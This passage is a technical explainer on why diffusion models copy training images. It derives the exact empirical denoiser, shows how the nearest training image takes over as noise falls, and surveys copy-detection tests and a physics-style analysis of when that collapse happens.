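# Why diffusion models memorise training images: how the nearest training example takes over the score as noise shrinks

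## Noise, denoising and the score

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from an array of random numbers and removing noise in small steps until a picture remains. Stable Diffusion, the text-to-image system, is a well-known example, and the same method produces video and sound. Developers train these models on collections of real images, and occasionally a model generates a nearly pixel-for-pixel copy of one of them.

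### Images as points

A digital image is a list of numbers. A colour image 32 pixels wide and 32 high has three numbers per pixel (red, green and blue), or 3,072 in all, so it is a point in a space with 3,072 dimensions. The distance between two images is the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their numbers. Much of the research on copying uses images of this size from CIFAR-10, a public collection with 50,000 training photographs in ten classes. Pixel values in this report run from −1 to 1.

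To add noise to a clean image y, one draws 3,072 independent random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ (sigma), and adds one to each pixel value:

x = y + σn

Here n is noise of standard deviation 1, and σ is the noise level. The picture looks slightly grainy at σ = 0.1, while nothing of it is visible at σ = 80. In 3,072 dimensions, the length of the added noise hardly varies from draw to draw and is close to σ√3,072, or about 55σ. Nearly all noisy versions of an image therefore lie in a thin spherical shell around it.

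### The training problem

During training a neural network receives a noisy image together with its noise level, and its output is an estimate of the clean image. The loss, the number that training pushes down, is the squared distance between the two. In the notation of Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2022), in *Elucidating the Design Space of Diffusion-Based Generative Models*, the network is a denoiser D, and at each noise level the loss is

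average over training images y and noise n of ‖D(y + σn, σ) − y‖²

A perfect denoiser, meaning one that minimises expected squared error, returns the average of all the clean images that x could have come from, weighted by probability. If a very noisy image came from a photograph of a cat with probability 0.7 and from one of a dog with probability 0.3, the perfect denoiser returns a pixel-by-pixel blend of 0.7 of the cat and 0.3 of the dog. When the noise is heavy, x could have come from almost any image, so the average is a blur. Karras and colleagues computed the perfect denoiser for CIFAR-10 and found that its output approaches the mean of the whole dataset as noise grows. When the noise is light, few candidates remain and the average is sharp.

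One network is trained on all noise levels, but some levels are sampled more often than others. Karras and colleagues draw the logarithm of σ from a normal distribution with mean −1.2 and standard deviation 1.2, which puts about two thirds of the training between σ = 0.09 and σ = 1. They had found that training reduced the loss much only in the middle of the range. At very low levels, the noise is too faint to pick out, and picking it out hardly matters. At very high levels, the correct denoised image is always close to the dataset average.

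Many networks estimate the noise n instead of the clean image. The two are equivalent, because subtracting σ times the estimated noise from x gives an estimate of the clean image. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025), a book-length introduction to the field, gives the conversions between all the usual choices of output. Here, "denoiser" means a network with any of these outputs.

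### The score

Blurring a collection of images with noise of level σ produces a cloud of noisy images, dense in some parts of the space and thin in others. The score at a point x is the gradient of the logarithm of that density: an arrow that points in the direction in which a noisy image becomes more probable fastest, with a length that gives the rate. Nobody can measure the density of images in 3,072 dimensions directly. A denoiser makes that unnecessary, because

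score(x, σ) = (D(x, σ) − x) / σ²

If y were the only clean image, its noisy versions would form one Gaussian cloud around it, and the score at x would be (y − x)/σ², an arrow from x back to y. With many clean images, the density is a sum of such clouds, and the score is the average of their arrows, each weighted by the probability that x came from that image. Because x and σ are the same in every arrow, only y needs averaging, and its weighted average is exactly what the perfect denoiser returns. Statisticians call this result Tweedie's formula. A network trained only on squared error therefore gives an estimate of the score.

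The score depends on which images go into the cloud, and the literature is often imprecise about this. Blurring the whole population of images from which the training set was drawn gives the true score. Blurring only the training images gives the empirical score. The training loss uses only those images, so it is smallest when the network reproduces the empirical score. The learned score is what a real network computes after finite training and with a finite number of weights. Most of the dispute over copying is about how far the learned score is from the other two.

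### From noise to a picture

Generation starts from pure noise at a high σ and lowers σ towards 0, moving the image along the path

dx/dσ = (x − D(x, σ)) / σ

Karras and colleagues obtain this by substituting the score identity into an earlier equation, dx = −σ · score · dσ. Sampling works because moving points along that equation's path takes them from the noisy distribution at one noise level to the noisy distribution at the next.

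A single small step shows the mechanics. If the sampler lowers the noise level from σ to σ′, the new image is

x′ = D + (σ′/σ)(x − D)

Each step moves the image straight towards a target, the denoiser's current output, and halving the noise level halves the remaining distance. The network then runs again on the new image, and the target shifts a little. Jumping from pure noise to σ = 0 in one step would land on the first target, the blurry dataset average, so samplers lower the noise gradually. Karras and colleagues lower σ from 80 to 0.002 before the final step to 0, and need 35 runs of the network for a CIFAR-10 image. They found that with a perfect denoiser the target changes mostly within a fairly narrow band of noise levels, so the path is nearly straight outside it.

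Other samplers add fresh noise at every step and remove slightly more than they added. In theory, this doesn't change the distribution of images at any noise level. *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (Mirafzali and Marinescu, 2026) treats this as a general result, in which every noisy process of this kind has, under mild conditions, a deterministic counterpart with the same distributions. With either kind of sampler, the path ends where the denoiser's output settles at the lowest noise levels, so if that output is a training image, the sampler reproduces it.

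### Converting between time scales

Papers on memorisation rarely describe the noise level in the same way. Physicists tend to use an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process, which shrinks the image while adding noise, and give the noise level as the time t in that process. The denoising diffusion probabilistic model (DDPM) of 2020 uses ᾱ (alpha-bar), the fraction of the signal's variance that is left. Flow matching, now common in large image models, mixes image and noise in proportions t and 1 − t. In each case, dividing the noisy image by the factor that multiplies y gives y + σn, so σ can be used to compare noise levels across papers.

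| Convention | Noisy image | Noise level σ | Clean end | Value at σ = 0.1 | Value at σ = 1 | Value at σ = 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise level | y + σn | σ | σ = 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 80 |
| Ornstein-Uhlenbeck time t | e^(−t) y + √(1 − e^(−2t)) n | √(e^(2t) − 1) | t = 0 | 0.005 | 0.35 | 4.4 |
| DDPM, ᾱ | √ᾱ y + √(1 − ᾱ) n | √((1 − ᾱ)/ᾱ) | ᾱ = 1 | 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.00016 |
| Flow matching time t | t y + (1 − t) n | (1 − t)/t | t = 1 | 0.91 | 0.5 | 0.012 |

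The Ornstein-Uhlenbeck row follows *Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models* (Biroli, Bonnaire and colleagues, 2024), whose theory of copying uses this time variable. *Improved Distributional Diffusion Models* (Martorella, Galashov and colleagues, 2026) extends that theory to flow matching in the same way, by equating the signal-to-noise ratio, which is 1/σ² in both.

Two differences in convention can cause mistakes when comparing noise levels. Time sometimes runs the other way. Where flow matching puts the data at t = 0, the formula becomes σ = t/(1 − t), and t = 0.9 means σ = 9 instead of 0.11. Mirafzali and Marinescu's survey uses one direction for diffusion models and the other for flows. The pixel scale also matters. A noise level of 0.1 on pixels from 0 to 1 is 0.2 on the scale from −1 to 1. Some papers also rescale their images to a standard deviation of 1, whereas Karras and colleagues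 use 0.5 for images on the −1 to 1 scale, so a σ from a paper that rescales to 1 needs roughly halving to match theirs.

### What counts as a copy

Experiments on small images mostly count a generated image as a copy if its distance to the nearest training image is less than one third of its distance to the second-nearest. Gu, Du and colleagues (2023), in *On Memorization in Diffusion Models*, took this rule from Yoon, Choi and colleagues' *Diffusion Probabilistic Models Generalize when They Fail to Memorize*, and justify the one-third threshold by its agreement with human judgement. A threshold on the nearest distance alone could wrongly flag a picture of empty sky, which is close to many training images without copying any. The ratio avoids this error because the picture's two nearest training images are about equally close to it.

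The exact threshold seems to matter little for broad trends, since *The Interplay of Data Structure and Imbalance in the Learning Dynamics* (2026) reports similar patterns at one twelfth, one sixth and one third. A more serious problem is that the rule can miss copies. If the training set contains the same photograph twice, a perfect copy is equally close to both, so the ratio is 1 and the rule classes the copy as new. Moving a picture a few pixels sideways or flipping it can also put it far from its source in pixel distance. The rule also measures only the share of generated images that are copies, so it doesn't show how many training images have leaked. In one experiment in *The Null Is the Hard Part* (Majhi and Bagchi, 2026), a model trained on 200 images produced 401 copies in 500 samples, by a similar pixel test, but they reproduced only 128 different images.

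The alternative is to compare images in a learned feature space. *A Self-Supervised Descriptor for Image Copy Detection* (2022) introduced SSCD, the network usually used for this. It turns an image into a list of numbers meant to change little under edits such as cropping and recolouring. Two images count as copies when the similarity of their lists exceeds a threshold, often 0.5, as in *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?* (2022).

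Pixel-distance and similarity tests give very different results on Stable Diffusion. Majhi and Bagchi tested 1,826 images that version 1.4 had generated from prompts known to trigger copying of 61 source images. Only 2.1% were pixel-level copies (the cut-off was a quarter of the typical spacing between real images), and these reproduced just 5 of the 61 sources. When similarity above 0.5 counted as a match, 39 of the 61 sources had at least one match. Most of the copying was of layout, which pixel distance barely detects.

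Feature similarity can also be high for images that are not copies. *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models* (2023) found high scores for pairs of images that share only a simple texture. *MONET* (2026), which used SSCD to remove duplicates from a training set, describes images with the same template but completely different data and titles that scored 0.91 and 0.92. It also classed pairs of real images scoring below 0.75 as related only in subject, which suggests that 0.5 is a lenient threshold for copying. For Stable Diffusion, however, Majhi and Bagchi found that only one of 2,365 control images scored above 0.5. A single feature vector for a whole image can miss fine details of layout or style, according to *Mitigating Memorization in Text-to-Image Diffusion* (2026).

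From here on, "copy" means an image that meets the one-third rule, unless another test is named. Percentages from different tests are not comparable.

### Holding an image and producing it

All of these tests look at outputs, but "memorisation" is also the usual word for a network's weights containing a training image. Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), in *The Files are in the Computer*, an essay written for lawyers, separate the two. In their definitions, a model has memorised a work if someone can reconstruct a near-exact copy of a substantial part of it from the model by any means, and it regurgitates the work when such a copy appears in its output. A model that regurgitates a work has therefore memorised it, but a model may also hold material that no ordinary prompt brings out, much as Google Books stores complete scans of pages it never displays. Counting copies among outputs therefore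 gives a lower bound on what the weights hold.

*Selective Underfitting in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that trained networks come close to the empirical score on the shells around their training images, but that a sampling path leaves those shells after a few steps, and the network no longer matches the empirical score from there on. So a network could in principle return a stored image whenever it receives a noisy version of it, yet almost never generate that image from pure noise.

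Recovering a training photograph from a slightly noisy copy is not evidence that a denoiser has memorised it, because the copy already contains the picture. Cooper and Grimmelmann make the same point with an imaginary model that repeats its prompt, which can output any painting without having memorised it. A test for memorisation needs an input that contains much less information than the output, such as a very noisy image or a short caption.

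### The puzzle

The training loss depends only on the training images. Its exact solution on a finite set is a known formula, and sampling with that formula returns only training images. Gu and colleagues confirmed this on CIFAR-10. But when they trained a network designed by Karras and colleagues on the same 50,000 images, with the same kind of loss and no data augmentation, it did not reproduce them. They compared 10,000 generated images with the training set at intervals during training and found no copies at any of these checks.

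The network makes new images only because it fails to solve the problem it was trained on. Yoon and colleagues even call memorisation and generalisation mutually exclusive in these models, unlike in ordinary supervised learning, where a network can fit its training data perfectly and still do well on new cases. The failure also depends on how the network is trained. When Gu and colleagues cut the training set to 1,000 images and trained for ten times the usual number of passes through the data, more than 90% of the output was copies.

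## The exact solution of the training problem, and how one image takes it over

For a finite training set, the best denoiser has an exact formula, which takes a few lines to derive because the training loss splits into a separate small problem for each noisy image.

### One noisy image at a time

Training adds noise to images picked at random, so the noisy images at level σ follow an equal mixture of N Gaussian clouds, one around each training image yᵢ. The density of the mixture is

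p(x, σ) = (1/N) Σᵢ G(x − yᵢ, σ)

Here G(v, σ) is the density of the noise at v, which is a constant times exp(−‖v‖²/(2σ²)).

A Gaussian density is never exactly zero, so any noisy image x could have come from any training image, though for most of them the probability is minute. The network has to give a single output D(x) for all these possible sources. Its expected loss at x is the squared distance from that output to each possible source, weighted by how often the source produces x:

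L(x) = (1/N) Σᵢ G(x − yᵢ, σ) ‖D(x) − yᵢ‖²

The total loss at this noise level is the sum of L(x) over all x. The output at one point does not appear in the loss at any other, so a function that can take any value anywhere can minimise L(x) separately at each x. Setting the gradient with respect to D(x) to zero gives

D(x, σ) = Σᵢ wᵢ yᵢ

wᵢ = exp(−‖x − yᵢ‖²/(2σ²)) / Σⱼ exp(−‖x − yⱼ‖²/(2σ²))

The constant in front of the exponential cancels. The weight wᵢ is the probability that x came from yᵢ, and the weights sum to 1. So the best possible denoiser for a finite training set is a weighted average of the training images, and only the weights change from one noisy image to another.

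This solution is unique, which completing the square makes plain:

L(x) = p(x, σ) ‖D(x) − Σᵢ wᵢ yᵢ‖² + a remainder that does not contain D(x)

Because p(x, σ) is positive everywhere and a network computes a continuous function, a network that gives any other output at x has a higher loss. The remaining loss comes from the spread of the possible sources around their average. No network can remove it, so even a perfect denoiser has a training loss above zero. *Memorization and Regularization in Generative Diffusion Models* (Baptista, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2025) proves the same result for the score and shows that it holds for any positive weighting of the noise levels. Training more on medium noise therefore changes how well a network does at each level, but not the function that minimises the loss.

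The score follows from the identity score = (D − x)/σ²:

score(x, σ) = Σᵢ wᵢ (yᵢ − x)/σ²

This is the empirical score, with its weights now written out.

Flow matching has the same solution, up to a rescaling of x. Gao and Li (2024), in *How Do Flow Matching Models Memorize and Generalize in Sample Data Subspaces?*, show that the best velocity at time t is Σᵢ wᵢ (yᵢ − x)/(1 − t), where each weight wᵢ depends on the distance from x to t·yᵢ, in units of 1 − t. Dividing x by t turns these weights into the ones above.

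It is hard to say who first discovered the formula. Since 1964, statisticians have used the same Gaussian-weighted average, called the Nadaraya–Watson estimator, to predict one quantity from another. Pascal Vincent supplied the link to network training in 2011 by showing that denoising with a squared loss is the same problem, up to a constant, as fitting the score of a dataset blurred by Gaussian noise. For diffusion models, Pidstrigach (2022), in *Score-Based Generative Models Detect Manifolds*, wrote out the mixture and noted that a network that minimised its loss perfectly would generate training examples. Later authors have derived the formula many times, and *On the Closed-Form of Flow Matching* (Bertrand, Gagneux and colleagues, 2025) cites five earlier papers that contain it.

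### How the weights change as the noise falls

Dividing one weight by another removes the sum in the denominator:

wᵢ/wⱼ = exp( (‖x − yⱼ‖² − ‖x − yᵢ‖²) / (2σ²) )

The relative weight of two training images depends only on the difference between their squared distances from x, divided by σ². A given difference therefore has little effect at high noise, but at low noise it gives nearly all the weight to the closer image. Suppose the squared distances from x to three training images are 100, 110 and 150.

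| Noise level σ | Weight of image 1 (squared distance 100) | Weight of image 2 (110) | Weight of image 3 (150) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.00000000001 |

At σ = 10 the denoiser returns something close to a plain average of the three images. At σ = 1 it returns image 1 with a trace of image 2, although image 2 is only 5% further away. Image 1 outweighs image 2 by about 150 to 1 at this noise level. Halving σ multiplies the exponent by four, so at σ = 0.5 the ratio is nearly 500 million to 1.

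The example keeps x fixed, whereas in training x is itself a noisy version of some image, and its distance from that image depends on σ. Take a noisy version of image 1, x = y₁ + σn, and let D be the distance between y₁ and another training image yⱼ. Then

‖x − yⱼ‖² − ‖x − y₁‖² = ‖(y₁ − yⱼ) + σn‖² − ‖σn‖² = D² + 2σ n·(y₁ − yⱼ)

The last term is the part of the noise that lies along the line between the two images, and it has a normal distribution. Writing n·(y₁ − yⱼ) = Dg, where g is a standard normal number, and dividing by 2σ² gives

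log(w₁/wⱼ) = D²/(2σ²) + (D/σ) g

The first term favours the true source and grows with the square of D/σ. The second is random and grows only in proportion to D/σ. The wrong image comes out ahead only if g is below −D/(2σ), which happens easily at high noise but is very unlikely at low noise.

If CIFAR-10 pixel values have a standard deviation of about 0.5, two photographs picked at random are typically about 39 apart (the square root of 2 × 0.25 × 3,072). With only those two in the training set, a noisy version of one is closer to the other in about 16% of cases at σ = 20, 2.6% at σ = 10 and 0.005% at σ = 5. The typical ratio of the original image's weight to the other's is 7 at σ = 20, 2,000 at σ = 10 and more than 10 trillion at σ = 5. The real training set has 49,999 other images, any of which might happen to be closer to the noisy image, so the takeover happens at a lower noise level.

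Bertrand and colleagues measured the takeover on the full CIFAR-10 dataset. They mixed 256 of its images with noise at a series of flow-matching times and compared the direction of the exact velocity with the direction towards the image in each mix. The two directions already agreed almost perfectly before t = 0.2, or σ = 4, which can only happen if the weights on all the other training images have practically vanished. An image at σ = 4 looks like pure static, since the noise is eight times as strong as the picture.

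### Shells that come apart

The distances in the three-image example are much smaller than real ones. For CIFAR-10, the noisy versions of each training image lie in a shell around it with a radius of 55σ. The shell is thin because the length of the noise has a standard deviation of only about 0.7σ, less than a fiftieth of the radius. Almost no noisy versions lie near the centre, even though the Gaussian density is highest there, because the region near the centre has so little volume in 3,072 dimensions.

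Two such shells can overlap almost completely or hardly at all, depending on σ. At σ = 20 both have a radius of about 1,108, and their centres are 39 apart. A random direction in a high-dimensional space is almost always nearly perpendicular to a given line, so the noise on image 1 is nearly perpendicular to the line between the two images. By Pythagoras, a typical noisy version of image 1 is then about √(1,108² + 39²) from image 2. This is less than one unit more than the radius, well within shell 2's thickness of about 14. At σ = 1 the same calculation gives a distance of 68 from image 2, but the radius is 55 and the thickness 0.7, so a typical point of one shell is far outside the other.

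The two spheres still intersect at σ = 1, because their centres are closer together than the sum of their radii. They separate completely only below σ = 0.35, but the intersection stops mattering well before then because it contains almost none of the noisy images.

The shells are a slightly coarser guide than the weights. At σ = 5 a typical noisy version of image 1 is still within the thickness of shell 2, so its distance from image 2 alone would not rule out image 2. But an unusually long draw of noise lengthens the distances to both images, and the weights depend only on the difference between these distances, which cancels the shared part. Only the noise along the line between the images remains. That is a single number, so the dimension does not appear in the formula for log(w₁/wⱼ). The dimension matters only through D, which tends to be larger for images with more pixels.

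Gao and Li prove an upper bound on the chance that no single image dominates. The bound is proportional to σ/M, where M is the smallest distance between any two training images, so it goes to zero as the noise does. But it also contains a factor of N(N − 1), which makes it nearly useless for estimating when the takeover happens. With 50,000 images and a threshold weight of 0.9, it drops below 1 only when σ is less than a ten-billionth of M. The normal distribution of g gives a much tighter bound. Adding up the chances that the noise favours each rival image enough to matter shows that at σ = M/12, one image already has more than 90% of the weight for at least 97% of noisy training images.

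### Following the path down

Takeover describes a single output of the denoiser. The sampler applies the denoiser many times to images it has produced, so showing that the path ends on a training image requires one more step in the argument.

Each step of the deterministic sampler mixes the current image with the denoiser's output. The exact denoiser's output is always a weighted average of training images, so after any number of steps the image is the starting noise, scaled down in proportion to σ, plus an average of training images. The noise is gone when σ reaches 0, so the exact solution can end only on a weighted average of training images. The remaining question is whether that average contains one image or several.

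Suppose that w₁ is very close to 1 at some noise level σ₀, so D ≈ y₁. The path equation becomes

dx/dσ = (x − y₁)/σ

and its solution is

x − y₁ = (σ/σ₀)(x₀ − y₁)

The path is a straight line to y₁, and the remaining distance is proportional to the noise level σ. In the Karras sampler, the last noise level above zero is 0.002, where the remaining difference is about 0.002 per pixel value. This difference is about a quarter of the gap between neighbouring brightness levels in an 8-bit image, and the final jump to σ = 0 removes it.

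This depends on w₁ staying close to 1, and it does, because the move towards y₁ widens the lead of y₁. Let m be the difference ‖x − yⱼ‖² − ‖x − y₁‖² at the start. When the noise level has fallen to a fraction r of σ₀, the difference is

(1 − r)D² + rm

so it climbs from m towards D² while the 2σ² that divides it shrinks. In the three-image example, m was 10 for image 2 at σ = 1. If images 1 and 2 are 10 apart, halving the noise level raises the difference to 55, and the weight ratio goes from e⁵ to e¹¹⁰. Had x stayed where it was, the ratio would have reached only e²⁰. The leader's advantage feeds on itself, and the path is committed.

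Baptista and colleagues prove this without the approximation D ≈ y₁. They divide the space into Voronoi cells, one for each training image, where each cell contains the points closer to that image than to any other. From any starting point, the path can approach only a training image or a point on the boundary between cells. If it approaches a point inside a cell, that point is the cell's training image, the whole path converges to it, and the distance to it falls at the same rate as σ.

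The proof runs in four steps:

1. Measuring progress by s = −log σ turns the path equation into dx/ds = D − x, a steady pull towards the denoiser's output, which goes on for ever because s has no upper limit.
2. If x is closer to y₁ than to every other image by a margin of δ² in squared distance, then w₁ is greater than 1/(1 + (N − 1) exp(−δ²/(2σ²))). For 50,000 images, a margin of δ = 5.6σ guarantees a weight above 0.99. Any fixed margin is therefore enough once σ is small.
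3. Take the part of the cell where the margin is at least δ². At low noise the pull on its edge points almost exactly at y₁, which is inside, so a path that has entered this region cannot leave it.
4. Inside the region D is very nearly y₁, and the straight-line solution applies with a small correction that dies away.

They prove it for the process used here, which only adds noise, and for the one that also shrinks the image.

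### The basin around each image

The slope of the score, meaning how the arrow changes as x moves, shows how firmly the exact solution holds a path once one image has taken over. Differentiating the formula gives

slope of the score = −1/σ² + C/σ⁴

where C is the variance of the training images along the direction in question, computed with the weights at x. When one image has nearly all the weight, the variance is nearly zero in every direction, so the slope is −1/σ² in every direction. The log density around y₁ is a round bowl turned upside down, and seen as a landscape in which the path runs downhill it is a basin with y₁ at the bottom. The basin sharpens quickly. The slope is −1 at σ = 1, −100 at σ = 0.1 and −10,000 at σ = 0.01.

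The empirical score has a slope near −1/σ² in every direction, but the true score does not. A photograph can change in many ways and still look real, as when a face turns slightly or the light gets warmer. If the possible images form a smooth surface in pixel space, then, as Mirafzali and Marinescu describe, the true score has a slope near −1/σ² only in the directions that lead off the surface, towards images that don't resemble anything. Along the surface its slope is far smaller. The true score therefore removes noise from a face without pulling it towards one particular face, whereas the empirical score pulls every departure from y₁ back, even when the departure leads to another realistic photograph.

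The same formula describes what happens between two images. Halfway between y₁ and y₂, with equal weights, the variance along the line joining them is D²/4, and the slope in that direction is

(1/σ²)(D²/(4σ²) − 1)

Along the line between two training images a distance D apart, the slope of the score at the midpoint is negative when σ is above D/2 and positive when it is below. At high noise, the noise clouds around the two images merge into a single peak of probability density, and nearby paths move towards the midpoint. When σ falls below D/2, the peak splits in two, and nearby paths move away from the midpoint.

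### Paths that start exactly in between

A path can still end on a boundary if it stays exactly equally far from the training points on either side. Baptista and colleagues give an example with two training points in a plane, at (1, 0) and (−1, 0). A path that starts on the vertical axis is equally far from both, so their weights are equal and the pull has no sideways component. The path moves along the axis and ends at (0, 0), which is neither training point. With photographs, the result would be a double exposure of two pictures.

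The balance is unstable. Near the midpoint between two images a distance D apart, a sideways offset u grows as the noise falls, in proportion to σ exp(D²/(8σ²)). It grows by a factor of more than 30,000 between σ = D/2 and σ = D/10. An offset that starts at less than a millionth of D can therefore be large enough by σ = D/10 to tip the weights decisively towards one image.

Starting noise is random, so one would expect it never to hit the exact balance that makes a path end on a boundary. Baptista and colleagues conjecture that this has probability zero, and their simulations support this, but they do not prove it. An argument about distributions seems to fill the gap. Sampling with the exact empirical score carries the distribution of noisy training images at one noise level to the distribution at the next, and at σ = 0 only the training images themselves remain. If the starting points follow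 the mixture at the highest noise level, the end points are therefore training images with probability 1, each equally often, and paths that end on a boundary have probability zero. Practical samplers start from plain Gaussian noise instead, but both starting distributions have positive density everywhere, so a set with probability zero under one also has probability zero under the other.

Exact duplicates are a harmless exception, because two copies of an image have equal weights at every noise level and their average is the image itself. Near-duplicates behave like duplicates until σ is well below the distance between them. For example, two photographs 0.5 apart are still blended at σ = 0.5, and the blend looks the same as either one.

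### Random samplers and imperfect scores

Samplers that add fresh noise at each step also end at a training image. Near y₁, the path fluctuates around its target with a spread of about σ, which vanishes as σ goes to zero. The distribution argument also applies here, because a random sampler that uses the exact score passes through the same distributions as a deterministic one. Unlike a deterministic sampler, whose path is fixed by its starting noise, a random sampler can still switch from one image to another while σ is high.

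Pidstrigach proves that a random sampler driven by the exact empirical score can end only on training images. Starting from the wrong noise changes only how often each image appears. To test this on CIFAR-10, he ran 1,000 random paths with the exact score of a mixture of 50,000 Gaussians, and the average distance from a path to its nearest training image fell to zero. When he replaced the exact score with a pretrained network, the average distance levelled off above zero and the sampler produced new images.

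He then damaged the exact score on purpose, which is a more informative experiment. Adding 1 to every component of the score, at every noise level, still produced near-perfect copies, about 0.07 from the closest training image, but they were copies of the palest pictures in the dataset. Subtracting 1 gave copies of the darkest. The basin explains why. With an error e, the score near y₁ is

(y₁ − x)/σ² + e = (y₁ + σ²e − x)/σ²

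so the error moves the target from y₁ to y₁ + σ²e. At σ = 1 an error of 1 moves every pixel value by half the range from black to white, which is plenty to steer the path towards pale pictures. At σ = 0.1 the shift is 0.01, hardly visible, and it goes on shrinking to nothing. The error can influence which image wins, but not whether an image wins.

Pidstrigach concludes from this that a model copies its training images if the difference between the learned and the empirical score stays within some fixed limit at all noise levels. To produce anything else, the difference has to grow without limit as σ approaches 0. A denoiser can meet this condition and still return plausible images. If its output at low noise is a slightly different picture, a fixed distance from the nearest training image, its score error is that distance divided by σ², which grows without limit. The condition therefore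 rules out only networks that follow the formula closely as σ approaches 0, and it doesn't guarantee that the others will make good images.

### Stopping early

Practical samplers never run the formula to exactly σ = 0, because the score there is infinite everywhere except on the training images. Li, Chen and Li (2024) show in *A Good Score Does not Lead to A Good Generative Model* that a random sampler that uses the exact empirical score and stops at a small σ outputs a randomly chosen training image with Gaussian noise of about that level still on it. They call this blurring, though it looks like grain. If the sampler ran all the way to σ = 0, it would output an image drawn uniformly from the training set.

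Their title refers to a second result, that the same score can be very accurate. With enough training images, the average error of the empirical score can be made as small as one likes, down to any chosen stopping level. By standard theorems, the sampler's output distribution is then close to the real one. Li and colleagues conclude that such theorems do not distinguish a model that creates from one that copies. This is a fair criticism of the theorems, but it has less force for photographs. For data confined to a bounded region, the number of images their proof needs grows exponentially with the ratio of the dimension to the stopping time. With that many images, the shells overlap heavily at the stopping level, and the noisy output is about as close to many training images as to the one it came from. With a realistic number of images, the empirical score at low noise is not close to the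 true one.

Changing the last step can keep the exact solution from reproducing a training image. In *Resolving memorization in empirical diffusion model for manifold data in high-dimensional spaces*, Lyu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) run the exact solution down to a chosen noise level, then go to zero noise in a single step. That step lands on the denoiser's current output, the weighted average of the training images, which is a copy if one image already dominates and a new point among several neighbours if they still share the weight. In their example, 70 training points lie on a circle, with neighbours roughly 0.1 apart, and the run stops at σ ≈ 0.3. The final step puts the samples close to the circle, in the gaps between training points.

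Lyu and colleagues also prove that for data on a smooth surface of five or more dimensions, samples made this way represent the population better than the training set does. So the exact empirical score leads to copying only when sampling follows it to noise levels below the takeover. However, the method works only if neighbouring images are close enough for their average to be a plausible image, and most CIFAR-10 photographs are too far apart. Averaging a truck and a horse with the same background, for example, gives a ghostly overlay of both, which is new but not realistic.

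### What the argument assumes

The results above describe the formula. They apply to a network only if it matches the formula at every point on the sampling path, which is hard to achieve.

The formula contains the whole training set, which for CIFAR-10 is about 154 million pixel values, and each evaluation compares x with all 50,000 images. A network has to reproduce the result from its weights alone.

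The exact denoiser is also very steep in places. As its input moves from image 1 towards image 2, its output changes from 90% image 1 to 90% image 2 over a distance of about 4.4σ²/D, where D is the distance between the images. For two photographs 39 apart, that is 0.11 at σ = 1 and 0.001 at σ = 0.1. Networks tend to learn smoother functions than this, at least at first, and the loss does little to correct them because almost no noisy training images fall in the narrow strip where the output switches.

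The loss has the same weakness everywhere off the shells. An error at x adds its squared size times p(x, σ) to the loss, and p(x, σ) is negligible at points that noisy training images almost never reach. The exact sampler's images remain on the shells because they follow the same distribution as the noisy training images at every noise level. A network's path starts from the same kind of noise, but its small errors accumulate from step to step and can carry the path to points where training has placed almost no constraint on the output. A very low training loss is therefore not enough for the proof to apply, because the network must also match the formula at the points its errors lead it to.

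## How the takeover depends on the number of images and their dimension

The more images a training set has, the further the noise has to fall before one of them takes over the exact solution. Biroli and colleagues calculated how far for the exact empirical score, using methods from the physics of glasses. They let the number of images N and the number of dimensions d go to infinity with ln N/d fixed. The calculation is not rigorous, but its main steps are short.

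### Three stages of sampling

Suppose the training images fall into two classes, such as horses and cars. Biroli and colleagues find that a path driven by the exact score goes through three stages. In the first, at the highest noise levels, it wanders at random and could still end in either class. In the second, it settles into one class and picks up the features that images of that class share, but no single training image attracts it yet. In the third, one training image attracts it, and the path ends there. They call the transition from the first stage to the second speciation, and the transition from the second to the third collapse.

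Speciation happens at about σ = √Λ, where Λ is the variance of the images along the direction in which they vary most. With two very different classes, this is roughly the direction from one class average to the other. Noise of level σ has variance σ² along that direction, so it hides the difference between the classes as long as σ² is well above Λ.

To test this, they trained networks on pairs of classes from four image collections, one of them at two resolutions. During sampling, they made two copies of the same noisy image at a chosen noise level, let each continue with its own random noise, and used a classifier to check whether both ended in the same class. When they copied at high noise, about half of the pairs did, as expected by chance. The share rose to 1 as the noise level at copying fell past the predicted value, and the curve had much the same shape on every dataset.

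### One image against all the others

Collapse comes down to a competition between two quantities. Take a noisy version of training image 1, x = y₁ + σn. The weight of image 1 is Z₁/(Z₁ + Z_rest), where

Z₁ = exp(−‖x − y₁‖²/(2σ²)) = exp(−‖n‖²/2)

Z_rest = Σⱼ exp(−‖x − yⱼ‖²/(2σ²)), summed over every training image except image 1

The squared length of the noise is close to d, so Z₁ is about exp(−d/2). The main text of the paper has an extra factor of ½ in the exponent of Z_rest, but the appendix has the correct form.

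Z_rest depends on how the images are distributed. In the simplest case, each of the d values of an image has an independent normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation s. This describes a single class, but the images of the other class lie further away and add almost nothing. Averaged over all the images that yⱼ could be, one term of the sum is

exp(−‖x‖²/(2(σ² + s²))) / (1 + s²/σ²)^(d/2)

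Since x is itself an image plus noise, its squared length is about d(σ² + s²), and the exponential is again exp(−d/2). This cancels against Z₁ and leaves

Z_rest/Z₁ ≈ N / (1 + s²/σ²)^(d/2)

At very high noise the denominator is close to 1, so the ratio is about N and image 1 has a weight of about 1/N, like every other image. As σ falls, the denominator grows without limit and image 1 wins. The two sides are equal at

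σ_C = s / √(N^(2/d) − 1)

In the Ornstein-Uhlenbeck time that Biroli and colleagues use, the same point is t_C = ½ ln(1 + s²/(N^(2/d) − 1)).

### Why the sum behaves like a glass

This derivation replaces Z_rest by its average over all possible training sets. That step needs justification, because a few rare training sets could raise the average far above the value in nearly all the others. Each term in Z_rest is the exponential of a large random number, so a training image that happened to lie extremely close to x would contribute an enormous amount.

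Physicists know this problem from the random energy model, which Bernard Derrida introduced around 1980 as a simple model of a glass. The model has a huge number of states, each with an energy drawn at random, and the probability of a state is proportional to exp(−energy/temperature). At high temperature, states of intermediate energy are so numerous that together they have nearly all the probability. Below a critical temperature, their number no longer makes up for their higher energy, and the system freezes into the few states with the lowest energy, a transition called condensation.

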